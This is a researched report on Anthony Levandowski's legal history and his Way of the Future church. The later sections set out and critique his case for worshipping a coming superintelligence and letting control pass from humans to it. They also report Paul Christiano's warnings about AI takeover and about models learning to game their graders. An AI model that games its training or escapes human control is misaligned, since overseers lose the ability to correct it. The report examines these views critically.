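# Anthony Levandowski's Way of the Future church and its worship of AI

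## Levandowski's career and his trade-secrets conviction

Anthony Levandowski, a French-American engineer born in Brussels in 1980, helped start Google's self-driving car project, which became the robotaxi company Waymo. In 2015 he set up Way of the Future, a religious corporation meant to worship a god built from artificial intelligence. He closed it at the end of 2020 and announced its revival in 2023. The church drew attention largely because of its founder, who had spent more than a decade building self-driving vehicles and had grown rich doing it. When the public learned of the church in 2017, he was already in the news as the engineer at the center of a lawsuit between Waymo and Uber.

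### From a motorcycle to Google

Levandowski studied industrial engineering and operations research at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2003 he and several fellow engineers began building Ghostrider, a self-driving motorcycle, for the DARPA Grand Challenge, a US military contest for driverless vehicles. It was the only two-wheeled entry in the 2004 and 2005 contests. In 2004 the team forgot to flip a switch that controlled its balance, and the motorcycle fell over at the starting line. The Smithsonian later added it to its collection. At the 2005 contest Levandowski met the Stanford roboticist Sebastian Thrun, and in 2007 Google hired both men and their team to work on Street View, its photographic map of the world's roads.

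While at Google, Levandowski had his own companies on the side. One of them, 510 Systems, designed the roof-mounted mapping box that Street View cars carried. Another, Anthony's Robots, turned a Toyota Prius into a driverless car that crossed the San Francisco Bay Bridge in 2008 for a television show. Google knew about both firms and bought them in 2011 for an estimated $20 million. Levandowski and Thrun had started Project Chauffeur, Google's self-driving car program, in 2009. Google spun it out in December 2016 as Waymo, a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet.

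Levandowski came to run Chauffeur's lidar team. A lidar sensor, mounted on the outside of a vehicle, sends out pulses of laser light and uses the reflections to measure the size, shape and distance of nearby objects. Google had spent millions of dollars designing its own lidar, and according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2019), that custom hardware was one of the main things that set Chauffeur apart from its competitors in 2015 and 2016. Prosecutors also alleged that in the spring of 2012 Levandowski had helped form another lidar company, Odin Wave, this time without telling his employer. It later became Tyto, and by 2015 it was trying to sell its sensors to self-driving companies, including Uber.

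### The move to Uber

According to the indictment, Levandowski downloaded Google's files while he was in talks with Uber, and this timing later did him great damage. By September 2015 he had decided to leave Google and start a company. That fall he began talking with Uber executives about investing in the company or buying it. On December 11 he downloaded about 14,000 hardware files from a password-protected Google server, and three days later he moved them to his personal laptop. The talks with Uber intensified the same month. He resigned on January 27, 2016, without notice. Uber signed a term sheet in February for his new company, the self-driving truck start-up Otto, and closed the deal in August. The price was $680 million, according to FreightWaves' *Uber reaches settlement with Waymo in trade secrets trial*. Uber then put him in charge of its self-driving program.

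Three separate legal cases came out of this, and press accounts often confuse them. Waymo sued Uber over trade secrets, confidential business information that the law protects from theft. Google brought a private arbitration case against Levandowski himself over his employment contracts. Later, the federal government prosecuted him.

### Waymo's suit against Uber

Waymo filed its suit in February 2017. Levandowski was not a defendant, though FreightWaves' *Former Uber exec files for bankruptcy after losing $179M dispute with Google* wrongly lists him as one. He invoked his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. William Alsup, the federal judge hearing the suit, ordered him to stay away from lidar work at Uber and referred the matter to federal prosecutors. Uber fired Levandowski in May 2017 for failing to cooperate with its internal investigation.

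Waymo's case against Uber reached a jury in San Francisco in February 2018, but the companies settled just before the fifth day of testimony (Carrier Management, 2018). According to *Uber's Waymo Settlement Seen as a Win for New CEO* (Morris, 2018), Uber gave Alphabet 0.34 percent of its equity, worth around $244.8 million, and agreed to keep Waymo's technology out of its products. Uber paid no cash. It had not yet gone public, so the dollar figure depends on a private valuation of the company at about $72 billion.

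In *Uber and Waymo Reach Settlement*, Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi (2018), expressed regret over how Uber had bought Otto and acknowledged that a couple of Waymo employees might have left with Google files. He also wrote that he did not believe any trade secrets had reached Uber, or that Uber had used Waymo's proprietary information in its cars. Waymo had alleged that the purchase of Otto was part of a conspiracy to steal its trade secrets. The case settled before the jury could decide between these accounts, so the $245 million settlement is poor evidence for either.

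### Google's arbitration award

Google had brought claims against Levandowski over his promises as an employee before Waymo sued anyone. *Uber may owe another $227 million to Google*, Business Insider's report on Uber's share-offering documents, dates those claims to October 2016. In *Court’s $179 Million Award Underscores Importance of Confidentiality Agreements*, the lawyer Aaron Goldstein (2020) counts at least four agreements on confidentiality, competition or the recruiting of colleagues that Levandowski signed at Google. A panel of three arbitrators held that he had broken his contracts by misusing Google's confidential information and trying to recruit its staff.

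Levandowski's lawyer, Neel Chatterjee, told FreightWaves that the arbitration "was not about trade secrets" and that two tech giants had used an engineer as a pawn. He was mostly right on the narrow legal point about trade secrets. The award was based on contract and on an employee's duty of loyalty, and the arbitrators did not have to decide whether anyone had committed a crime. But the breaches they found included misuse of confidential information, so the case involved more than people changing jobs.

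The arbitration award against Levandowski was $127 million in March 2019 and had grown to $179 million when a San Francisco judge confirmed it on March 4, 2020. Paresh Dave of Reuters attributed the increase to interest and attorneys' fees. Levandowski filed for bankruptcy that day, listing assets of $50 million to $100 million and debts of $100 million to $500 million. Lior Ron, his co-founder at Otto and co-respondent in the arbitration, had settled for $9.7 million in February 2020.

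Uber had agreed, as part of hiring Levandowski, to cover judgments against him, but now disputed that it owed anything. He sued in July 2020. Gizmodo's *Anthony Levandowski, Engineer at Center of Uber v. Waymo, Sentenced* reports that he wanted Uber to pay the $179 million, plus at least $4.128 billion from Uber Freight, the trucking business that grew out of Otto. The second sum was roughly the value of the entire unit. In February 2022 the parties negotiated a settlement under which Uber would pay Google a substantial part of the debt and Levandowski between $25 million and $30 million.

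### The criminal case

A federal grand jury indicted Levandowski on August 15, 2019, on 33 counts of theft and attempted theft of trade secrets. A conviction required proof that he intended to use the secrets for the economic benefit of someone other than Google, knowing that this would injure Google. Each count carried up to ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Indicted For Alleged Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2019).

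Each count named one file. Twenty-six of the files were lidar hardware designs from the December 11 download, such as receiver schematics, laser-pulse circuits and motor layouts. The other seven came from Google's shared corporate drive and included calibration instructions, a testing manual and an internal planning document titled "Chauffeur TL weekly updates – Q4 2015". According to the indictment, he took the planning document, named in count 33, on January 11, 2016, about two weeks before he resigned.

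Under a plea agreement reached in March 2020, Levandowski agreed to plead guilty to count 33, and prosecutors dropped the other 32 counts. He formally entered the plea on August 4. The count concerned a planning document with confidential details of the project's progress, which he acknowledged downloading to benefit himself and Uber. He agreed that a reasonable estimate of the resulting loss was up to $1.5 million. That is much less than the other sums involved, but it covers only the harm from one stolen document, whereas the arbitration award arose from years of employment under contracts he had broken.

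Besides the theft of a spreadsheet, Levandowski also admitted downloading thousands of Chauffeur files to his own laptop as he prepared to leave. Prosecutors put that wider conduct before the judge, who was again Alsup. The plea did not establish that Google's lidar designs ended up in Uber's cars.

Alsup sentenced him the same day to 18 months in prison and three years of supervised release, with a $95,000 fine and $756,499.22 in restitution to Waymo, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. Alsup called it "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen" and "massive in scale." Prosecutors had asked for 27 months. Alsup insisted on prison because he said a lighter penalty would give a "green light to every future brilliant engineer to steal trade secrets," Gizmodo reported, citing Reuters. Levandowski apologized to his former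 colleagues at Google for betraying their trust. Alsup delayed the start of the sentence until the risk from COVID-19 had subsided.

### The pardon

Levandowski had not begun his prison sentence when President Donald Trump gave him a full pardon on January 20, 2021, the last day of Trump's first term. The pardon was one of 73 announced together. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary Regarding Executive Grants of Clemency* (2021) justified it by saying that Levandowski had led Google's efforts to create self-driving technology, had "paid a significant price for his actions" and planned to use his talents for the public good. The statement named thirteen supporters, including the investor Peter Thiel and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the virtual-reality company Oculus. It also quoted Alsup, who had called Levandowski a "brilliant, groundbreaking engineer that our country needs."

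The quotation is genuine but selective, because at the same sentencing the judge also called the theft the biggest of its kind he had seen. The press secretary's description of the offense, "a single criminal count arising from civil litigation," is also accurate but incomplete. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count, and the prosecution grew out of Alsup's referral from the Waymo suit, but the description omits the 14,000 files. The statement does not suggest that he was innocent.

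The pardon spared Levandowski prison but did not cancel the arbitration award he owed Google, because that was a private debt. Negotiations over the debt continued for another year.

### Pronto and Atoms

In 2018 Levandowski co-founded Pronto, which began with a driver-assistance system for commercial trucks, a much less ambitious goal than a fully driverless car. He explained at a freight conference in May 2019 that the field had "kind of hit the ceiling" because computers could not cope with everything that happens on a road. He stepped down as chief executive that August, after the indictment, and returned to the job in September 2021, eight months after the pardon.

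Pronto then moved from public roads to quarries and mines, where it fits self-driving equipment to haul trucks that customers already own. When Pronto bought its rival SafeAI in July 2025, Levandowski said the aim was to become "the first profitable autonomous vehicle company." Pronto says its trucks hauled over two million tonnes in under eight months at a Texas quarry owned by Heidelberg Materials, a building-materials group. The two companies plan to equip more than 100 trucks across about a dozen sites.

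Pronto's largest investor was Travis Kalanick, the Uber co-founder who had bought Otto before shareholders forced him out as chief executive in 2017. On March 13, 2026, Kalanick unveiled a robotics company called Atoms and said he was about to acquire Pronto, according to *Travis Kalanick sees benefits of being in stealth mode for 8 years* (Ma, 2026). Later reports date the purchase to that month. Pronto confirmed it in April and described itself as the core of a new mining division, according to InvestMETS's *Pronto ‘officially’ acquired by Kalanick’s Atoms*. Levandowski was still Pronto's chief executive in July, when it signed a partnership with the Japanese equipment maker Hitachi Construction Machinery, according to International Mining's *Hitachi Construction Machinery & Pronto partner on global autonomous mining* (2026).

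On September 6, the Financial Times reported that Atoms was developing robotaxi technology and that Levandowski was leading the work. People familiar with the plans also told the newspaper that Atoms had held early talks about running the technology on Uber's network and that Uber had invested $100 million in Atoms. Popa (2026), in *Uber put $100m into Kalanick's Atoms, which hired Levandowski*, compares that investment with the newspaper's estimate that the Waymo litigation had cost Uber close to $350 million.

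Atoms denied the Financial Times report. It told the newspaper that it makes industrial software and has "no plans to enter the saturated robotaxi market," but added that Uber is a partner and can use its technology for ride-hailing "if it is helpful," as quoted in PYMNTS's *Uber Co-Founder Eyes Return to Ride-Hailing With Atoms Startup*. Popa found the combination odd. The two statements are easier to reconcile if Atoms means only that it will not run its own taxi service, since it could still build the driving system and let Uber operate the cars. In that case, much of the report could also be true, including the part about Levandowski.

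## Way of the Future as an organisation, and doubts about its sincerity

Levandowski registered Way of the Future with the state of California in September 2015, while he was still working at Google, but did not announce it. Wired found the records two years later, during the Waymo lawsuit, and other outlets repeated the story within days. Solon (2017) reported in the Guardian article *Deus ex machina* that the church's team had not responded to requests for more information.

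### The filings and the two founding years

The state filing commits the church to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence" and to improve society through "understanding and worship of the Godhead." Godhead was the church's word for the AI it expected to exist one day. The University of Chicago Divinity School's *Deus ex Machina*, an essay on religion and science fiction, notes that "realization" could mean discovering a Godhead that already exists or building a new one.

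Levandowski's wording was slightly different in a filing with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Greg Epstein's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* quotes the filing, which gives the church's purpose as "the realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence," which people would develop using computer hardware and software. Saying that people would develop the Godhead removes most of the ambiguity about whether it already exists.

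It is less clear when Levandowski applied to the IRS for tax exemption. On September 28, Hackett (2017) wrote in *The Self-Driving Car Engineer Uber Fired After Google Sued Worships AI* that the church had not yet sought it. The church did obtain exempt status, so either he applied soon afterwards or Hackett's information was out of date.

Sources disagree about the founding year because the church became a legal entity in 2015 but had no public existence until 2017. *If Not a Religion, Then What?*, a peer-reviewed paper on how states might treat AI religions, wrongly puts the registration in 2017. Gizmodo makes the opposite mistake and dates the wording of the tax filing to 2015. The church dissolved in 2020, but many accounts give 2021, when the news came out.

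The state records list Levandowski as the church's unpaid president and chief executive. He also took the title of "Dean," with authority to appoint the board of directors, according to Patheos' *The Church of Artificial Intelligence Develops Its Theology* (2017). Because he chose the board, he answered to nobody in particular. It is also uncertain how much anyone else was involved. In October 2017 Forbes reported that an Uber executive listed as holding a role in the church said he had not known about it.

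### What Levandowski planned and what existed

In November 2017 Levandowski gave Wired his first public interview since Waymo sued Uber. According to Business Insider's *Ex-Google executive Anthony Levandowski is founding a church*, he described a church with public worship ceremonies, probably a physical place of worship, and a gospel called "The Manual," which he was writing himself.

The same month, Brean (2017) observed in *All Hail The Godbot* that the church had no building, worshippers, doctrine, scripture or rituals. This was a little harsh on a group that was only starting to explain itself in public, but little had changed by the time it closed. Graziosi (2021), in *Alexander Levandowski* (the headline gets his first name wrong), reported that the church never had a physical location and did not appear to hold regular meetings or ceremonies. None of the reports on the closure mentions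 a finished Manual.

The church had a website, but it was not very religious. In July 2019, HillFaith's *Artificial Intelligence Church Founder Removes God From His Driver-less Cars Vision* reported that the writer Brendan Dixon had noticed the site no longer mentioned "god." Its statement of beliefs put the age of the universe at 13.7 billion years and declared, "There is no such thing as 'supernatural' powers." The church's stated aims were to educate people about machines that would surpass human abilities and to prepare for a smooth transition, which could also be the aims of an advocacy group.

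The finances also suggest that the church did little. It held $175,172 when it closed, and the balance had not changed since 2017. Even a small active congregation takes in gifts and pays bills, so a balance that stayed the same for about three years makes it unlikely that the church was hiring staff, renting rooms or paying for research into a machine god.

### Closure and revival

Levandowski dissolved the church at the end of 2020, while he was bankrupt and facing prison. The date comes from state and federal records that TechCrunch found and Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* summarized. The news broke in February 2021, a month after his pardon, and headlines about a pardoned executive shutting his church could give the false impression that the pardon came first.

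Levandowski gave the church's whole balance to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil-rights law organization. He told TechCrunch that the protests over the police killing of George Floyd in the summer of 2020 had prompted the choice, and he praised the fund's "really important work in criminal justice reform." A US charity that dissolves must pass its assets on for charitable purposes, so he could choose the recipient but could not have kept the money or used it to pay Google.

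Levandowski explained the gift but did not say why he closed the church. Graziosi reports only that he had been considering closing it for some time and that his views on AI had not changed. His legal troubles are an obvious possible reason, though he may have decided that an organization that held no meetings was not worth the annual paperwork.

Commentators took the closure as final. In May 2021, The Next Web's *The Church of AI is dead* said that Levandowski did not seem interested in reviving the church. Buck, in *The Way of the Future is now a thing of the past*, wondered whether the church had been the first to show that worshipping AI was a dead end.

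In November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT, Levandowski announced on Bloomberg's series *AI IRL* that he was reviving the church under the same name. He said it already had "a couple thousand people" who wanted to build a spiritual connection with AI. Business Insider's *Former Google engineer and Trump pardonee Anthony Levandowski relaunches his AI church* (2023) quotes him asking how a person in rural America relates to AI and what it means for their job. He said the church would let such people "understand and participate and shape the public discourse" about how companies should build the technology.

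Gizmodo found this message a little less mystical than the old one, but Levandowski had not dropped the religious claims. In the same interview, he said AI could bring about what other religions call "Heaven on Earth," with plenty of free time and amazing entertainment, according to DailyAI's *Levandowski relaunches his “Way of the Future” AI church*. He said he called the organization a church because he expected AI to do much of what believers expect of God.

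Levandowski is the only source for the membership figure of a couple of thousand. Many outlets printed it, which makes it look better supported than it is. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023), a newsletter's record of religious groups, repeated it and credited the website ZeroHedge, which had no part in the interview. The reports also don't make clear whether these were members, names on a mailing list or people who had expressed interest.

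There appears to be no published record since then of a membership roll, a meeting or a new legal registration. Later discussions treat the church mainly as history. *If Not a Religion, Then What?* refers to its "potential revival," which seems to imply that the 2023 announcement did not amount to one. Australia's national broadcaster covered AI and religion in *Is it possible for an AI to 'hasten the coming of Christ's* (2025), where the news item was a start-up building a Christian AI and Way of the Future was discussed as "lore."

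### Joke, tax device, publicity or sincere project

Brean suggested early on that the church might be a prank, a scam, a tax dodge or an expression of genuine hope. The New Republic's *Silicon Valley's Religious Drive* said that only Levandowski knew whether he believed in it. The dates and the accounts still make some of these explanations much less likely than others.

Way of the Future was probably not a joke. The idea did attract jokes. TechNewsWorld quotes one commentator, Josh Crandall, who predicted a partnership with the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a well-known parody religion. But parody needs an audience, and Levandowski kept his church quiet for two years. He then gave Wired a three-hour interview in which he insisted that he was serious, and he has never said that it was a joke. The best evidence that he wasn't serious is the Uber executive's surprise, since someone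 who took an official form seriously would be unlikely to add a colleague's name without telling him. But the surprise could equally be explained by carelessness, or by a casual conversation that the two men remembered differently.

The church's finances contradict the tax explanation. If Levandowski had given the church all the money it had and deducted the full amount at 39.6 percent, the top federal income tax rate in 2017, he would have given up $175,172 to save about $69,000. He drew no salary from the church, and its money eventually went to an unrelated charity. His fortune ran to tens of millions of dollars, so if the church was a tax shelter, he hardly used it. *Worship the robots* (Dills, 2017) recounts that he denied it was one in the Wired interview, though his denial is weaker evidence than the finances. He might have meant to put in more money later, but he had about three years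 to do so after the story broke, and the balance did not change.

Publicity is harder to dismiss as a motive. It cannot explain why Levandowski founded the church, because he registered it 17 months before Waymo sued Uber and said nothing about it. But it could explain why he ended his silence in November 2017 with an interview about a machine god. By then he had lost his job at Uber, and the trial was less than three months away. Accused of taking his employer's files, he might well have preferred to appear in the press as a visionary. Dills was tempted to take him at his word but could not forget that he was accused of cheating an employer to profit from the sale of Otto. If the interview was meant to improve his reputation, though, it was an odd choice. Axios listed the story's timing, in the middle of the lawsuit, among the reasons the church was controversial from the start.

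There is decent evidence that Levandowski sincerely believes AI will become something like a god. He said so in 2017, his views had not changed when the church closed, and he said it again in 2023, when he had been pardoned and no longer had a criminal case to distract people from. The evidence that he meant to run a church is much weaker. EnterpriseAM quotes his 2017 account of the church's purpose: "The idea needs to spread before the technology," and "The church is how we spread the word." That describes a way to publicise an idea, which he could sincerely have wanted.

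Levandowski did little to promote the church. Epstein, who was writing a book about technology as a religion and would have been a very receptive audience, tried many times between 2018 and 2021 to reach him for comment and never got an answer. Epstein suspects that Levandowski stayed silent because he had returned to mainstream technology circles, where an obscure AI divinity would have been awkward. Most likely, Levandowski sincerely held the belief, set up an organization to promote it, and then neglected the organization when he had lawsuits and companies to deal with.

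### Whether it was a religion

Official paperwork does not settle whether Way of the Future was a sincere religious organisation. California let Levandowski form a religious corporation without requiring anyone to attend or worship. The IRS looks for certain features in a church, including a distinct legal existence, a recognized creed, ordained ministers, an established place of worship, a regular congregation and regular services, though no single feature is decisive. Way of the Future had its own legal existence and a creed of sorts on its website, but apparently little else from the list. *If Not a Religion, Then What?* examines the legal questions of how states should define religion and whether protections for freedom of religion or belief cover a group like this one.

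Many religions wait for someone who has not arrived, so it is a weak objection that the Godhead did not exist yet. A commentator in TechNewsWorld compared hopes for a superintelligent AI to the 1950s belief that UFOs would bring enlightenment, and noted that millennial movements often expect a messiah.

The church's lack of religious practice matters more. Epstein borrows a phrase from the religion scholar Robert Orsi, who says humans have always been "in relationship" with gods, angels, devils and spirits. On that view, a religion consists of things people do, such as praying to a god, thanking it or fearing it, so a prediction about computers would not be a religion even if everyone who made it were sincere. Epstein calls the church possibly "the most formal attempt" to gather believers around the fear of an all-powerful artificial god, and most of what survives of it is paperwork.

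The Chicago essay compares the church with E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which people who live underground come to worship the machine that feeds and entertains them and to venerate its instruction manual. The committee in charge makes the worship official only because the public demands it, whereas Levandowski set up the institution first. In *AI Worship as a New Form of Religion*, the philosopher Neil McArthur (2023) argues that people will inevitably begin to see chatbots as higher beings, because chatbots write fluently and imitate emotion. If he is right, AI religions will grow out of daily use, much as in Forster's story, and will not need an engineer to incorporate them.

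Theta Noir, an artists' collective founded in 2020, has nearly everything that Way of the Future lacked. It began as a music and performance project and now has symbols, videos, poetry and live rituals, all devoted to MENA, a future AI that it expects to be benevolent and all-powerful. The journalist Mathew Ingram quotes a Vice report that lists paid membership tiers and an online store for NFTs (digital collectibles). Yet the group's website calls the work performance art. When Vice asked the founder, Mika Johnson, whether Theta Noir was an aspiring AI cult, he replied, "That's really hard for me to comment on," and said that the aim was to "project a positive future", not to make money.

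The anthropologist Beth Singler nevertheless classifies Theta Noir as a new religious movement, the usual scholarly term for recently founded faiths. In *AI nature cult*, Richard Coyne (2026) quotes a chatbot's description of the group as "less an established AI religion than a meticulously produced performance of one." Coyne himself suggests that AI cults may be most instructive in showing what religious experience is not like.

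Singler's classification is easier to defend than it first appears. People can take part in a ritual without settling what they believe about it, and members of many old religions do so every week. Theta Noir gives its followers something to take part in. Levandowski said he believed, but by every available account of the original church, he organised no activities for any followers he may have had.

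## The argument for worshipping AI and handing over control peacefully

Levandowski never set out his doctrine as a formal argument. His reasons are scattered across the 2017 interview with Wired, the church's website and his remarks in 2023. Put in order, they come to roughly this:

1. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work, is coming.
2. Something so much smarter than people is in effect a god.
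3. Control of the planet will pass to it.
4. How people treat it beforehand will affect how it treats them afterwards.
5. So people should accept it, help it and worship it.

The numbered version of the argument is a reconstruction, and Levandowski might dispute parts of it. The link to worship is the least explicit part. Patheos, which quotes the interview at length, credits the interviewer, Mark Harris, with the remark that people can influence a deity only "through prayer and worship." Still, the church's filings name worship as one of its purposes.

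### Whether a superintelligence is coming

Levandowski told Wired that computers smarter than humans were "inevitable" and "guaranteed to happen" (Gizmodo Australia), though he did not expect them "next week or next year" (Business Insider). Many people who share this expectation talk about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself faster than humans can follow. In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister that AI companies already use AI to build their next models and that it is "highly uncertain" how far this will go, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

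Seven months before Levandowski's interview, the technology writer Kevin Kelly had rejected the expectation of a superhuman AI takeover in *The AI Cargo Cult*, calling it closer to religious belief than to anything based on evidence (Kelly, 2017). His main objection was that intelligence has no single scale. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but that does not make it smarter than a person. Kelly expected engineers to build many kinds of machine mind, each strong in some ways and weak in others, because no design can be best at everything. He saw no sign that machine intelligence was growing exponentially. He also argued that thinking alone does not produce knowledge. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider, and living cells respond to experiments at their own pace.

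Kelly's point about scales weakens Levandowski's phrase "a billion times smarter than the smartest human," which has no clear meaning without a scale. It weakens Levandowski's argument less, because an AI could take control without outdoing people at everything if it were better at the things that bring power, such as planning, persuasion and writing software.

Recent results count against the prediction that AI would stay specialized. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard set-up, and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. In this test, a system explores unfamiliar environments and works out the goals without instructions in words. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts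 against the previous 18 months and found that most people had expected slower progress than occurred, while leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

Those leaders now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, soon. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects it in two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026). His co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional estimate of 65 percent for "Minimal AGI" before 2028, Digg reported in November 2026. Both men have a commercial interest in the subject, but Todd's results are a reason not to dismiss their forecasts because of it.

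Minimal AGI would also be a long way from a god. Levandowski's argument requires AI to go well beyond human ability, and some serious researchers think it could do so quickly. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Levandowski's first premise is therefore much more plausible than it looked in 2017, but still not guaranteed. Kelly's argument about experiments has held up better than the rest of his case, but it suggests that a superintelligence would transform the world more slowly, not that nobody could build one.

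### Whether it would be a god

Levandowski used the word "god" because he could think of no other word for something with so much knowledge and reach. He did not mean a god that "makes lightning or causes hurricanes." In 2023 he spoke of things that can "see everything, be everywhere, know everything" and might guide people as God would, according to CathNews' *Former Google engineer’s AI church* (2023). He also saw an advantage over older gods, because believers could "talk to God, literally, and know that it's listening."

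Many religious critics consider this plain idolatry. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a note on AI that does not mention Way of the Future, applies the biblical ban on idols to any attempt to put a human artifact in God's place. The Vatican thinks AI may be more seductive than the idols in the Psalms, which have mouths but cannot speak, because AI can speak, or at least seem to. The note describes AI as "a pale reflection of humanity," made by human minds from human material, so people who worship it are really worshipping humanity.

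Patheos made a similar charge against the church itself in 2017, calling its doctrine a high-tech version of animism in which people make a god, fear it and then try to placate it. The religion scholar Candi Cann saw much the same thing as the Vatican but did not condemn it. According to Big Think's *This New Religion From a Silicon Valley Pioneer Worships AI*, she said that AI "can reflect the best of humans back to us," which people then worship, and she compared this to Hindu avatars, the earthly forms of deities.

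The charge of idolatry assumes a real God whom the machine displaces, so it would not trouble Levandowski, whose website rejected the supernatural. A related objection that doesn't depend on a real God is that worship usually implies its object deserves it, and great intelligence does not make something good or just. Brian Wilson, a historian of American religion, raised a version of this in TechNewsWorld's *The Rise of AI* when he asked what kind of wisdom the AI would offer. Levandowski had asked what else, besides a god, anyone could call something so much smarter than a human, but it could also be called a very powerful machine.

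He could reply that many people have worshipped gods they feared more than they admired, and have made sacrifices to them in return for rain or victory. That is true, and the Godhead might well count as a god in that sense. But this kind of worship is a bargain, and it is only worth making if the other side is likely to keep it.

### Who would be in charge

Levandowski argued that humans run the planet because they are smarter than other animals and can build tools and apply rules. If something much smarter appeared, it would be in charge instead. He called this change the Transition rather than the singularity, and wanted it to be "peaceful" and "serene," with control passing "from humans to whatever." He expected a superintelligence to look after the planet better than humans do.

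The church's website opened with a milder version, a transition in who is in charge "from people to people + 'machines'," as HillFaith quoted it in 2019. Anyone who read only that line would have thought humans were going to keep a share of control, whereas the interview describes giving it up. The two versions don't quite contradict each other, because the site also said that machines might have "a path for becoming in charge" as they grew smarter, so sharing control could be the first stage of a full handover.

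The comparison with other animals leaves out that people design AI, train it and decide what equipment it can use, whereas chimpanzees did none of this for humans. An AI could therefore be much smarter than its makers without automatically ruling them. Levandowski answered that restraints would fail because the AI would be "stronger than any chains you could put on."

He has some expert support on this point. The AI Security Institute said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and no reliable proof shows they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Patel reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

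Christiano reaches the opposite conclusion to Levandowski. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems would "call the shots" and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. This resembles Levandowski's Transition, but Christiano called it "a terrible situation" and thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process. He wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

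The British government also wants to prevent a handover. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and that elected governments must shape the technology's future, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants an international agreement that lets people tell when AI is going wrong and step in. This goal doesn't refute a prediction that humans will lose control. But companies and governments could slow down or refuse to build systems they cannot control, and if enough of them did, the Transition would not happen.

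Levandowski's later remarks are hard to reconcile with the idea that the handover is inevitable. In 2023 he said he wanted to help ordinary people shape the debate about AI, which makes sense only if the public still has something to decide.

### Raising a god

Levandowski argued that early treatment of an AI matters mostly by comparing it to raising a gifted child. "We're in the process of raising a god," he said, calling this a tremendous opportunity. He argued that parents who worry their child might do bad things encourage the child, let it play with others and try to fix the problem rather than lock it up. He admitted that this "may not work out," but he doubted that an AI would be "friendly when the tables are turned" if people had been aggressive toward it. He hoped the AI would see humans as "beloved elders" and let them keep their rights.

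Gizmodo Australia objected that parents handle a difficult child by rewarding good behavior, setting reasonable limits and getting expert advice, not by worshipping the child in the hope of avoiding a tantrum. This is a good objection. Levandowski could answer that parents give up their authority once a child grows up, but that supports careful upbringing rather than worship.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that children usually return some of the kindness they receive because humans evolved to form attachments and repay favors, whereas an AI has whatever tendencies its training produces. Greater intelligence does not solve the problem of alignment, which is making an AI pursue the goals that people intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could fully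 understand gratitude and predict when a human would feel it without being grateful itself.

Christiano's Toronto warning shows how this could happen. According to *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026), he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. In outline, a developer sets a task, a person or program grades the result, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader cannot tell good work from work that only looks good, training encourages both. A model that acted warmly toward its human elders would score well whether or not it would keep treating them well once nobody could correct it. Christiano thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he does not expect them to be enough for a superintelligence.

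Early treatment matters, but mainly the treatment an AI gets from the engineers who choose its training data and design its tests. A congregation would have little part in that. The church's best reply, which Levandowski does not seem to have made, is that language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so what ordinary people write about AI might affect how it behaves. His plan to spread the idea before the technology arrived would then make some sense. But it is unclear whether devotional writing would teach an AI to care about people or merely to expect devotion.

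Levandowski also compared humanity's future with the lives of animals. "Do you want to be a pet or livestock?" he asked. Pets get food, grooming and medical care, he said, while an animal that bites and barks can expect worse. He warned against taking the analogy too far, but it has a basic flaw, because whether an animal is a pet or livestock depends mostly on what its owner wants it for and little on how well it behaves. Farmers breed livestock to be docile, and they slaughter cattle that never gave them any trouble.

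### Whether worship would pay

If nobody knows how the Godhead will behave, worship might still seem like a sensible precaution that takes little effort. Consider an example with numbers invented for this report. Suppose worship takes 1 unit of time and effort. A grateful AI gives its worshippers 10 units of benefit, and an indifferent AI ignores them. An AI hostile to flattery, perhaps because its designers trained it to distrust manipulation, does them 10 units of harm. People who do not worship get 0 in every case.

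| How the AI responds to worship | Worship | No worship |
|---|---|---|
| Grateful | +9 | 0 |
| Indifferent | −1 | 0 |
| Hostile to flattery | −11 | 0 |

Worship benefits the worshipper only if the AI is grateful. Its expected value is 10 times the probability of gratitude, minus 10 times the probability of hostility, minus 1. With a 20 percent chance of gratitude and a 10 percent chance of hostility, the expected value is zero. If gratitude and hostility are equally likely, it is negative, and raising the reward and the harm by the same amount doesn't change it.

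Even a kind AI would not necessarily reward worship. If it cared about people in general, it would also look after those who never prayed to it, and the worshippers would have wasted their effort. Worship helps only if the AI favors some people over others, which is roughly what Levandowski expected, since he wanted it to know "who helped it get along."

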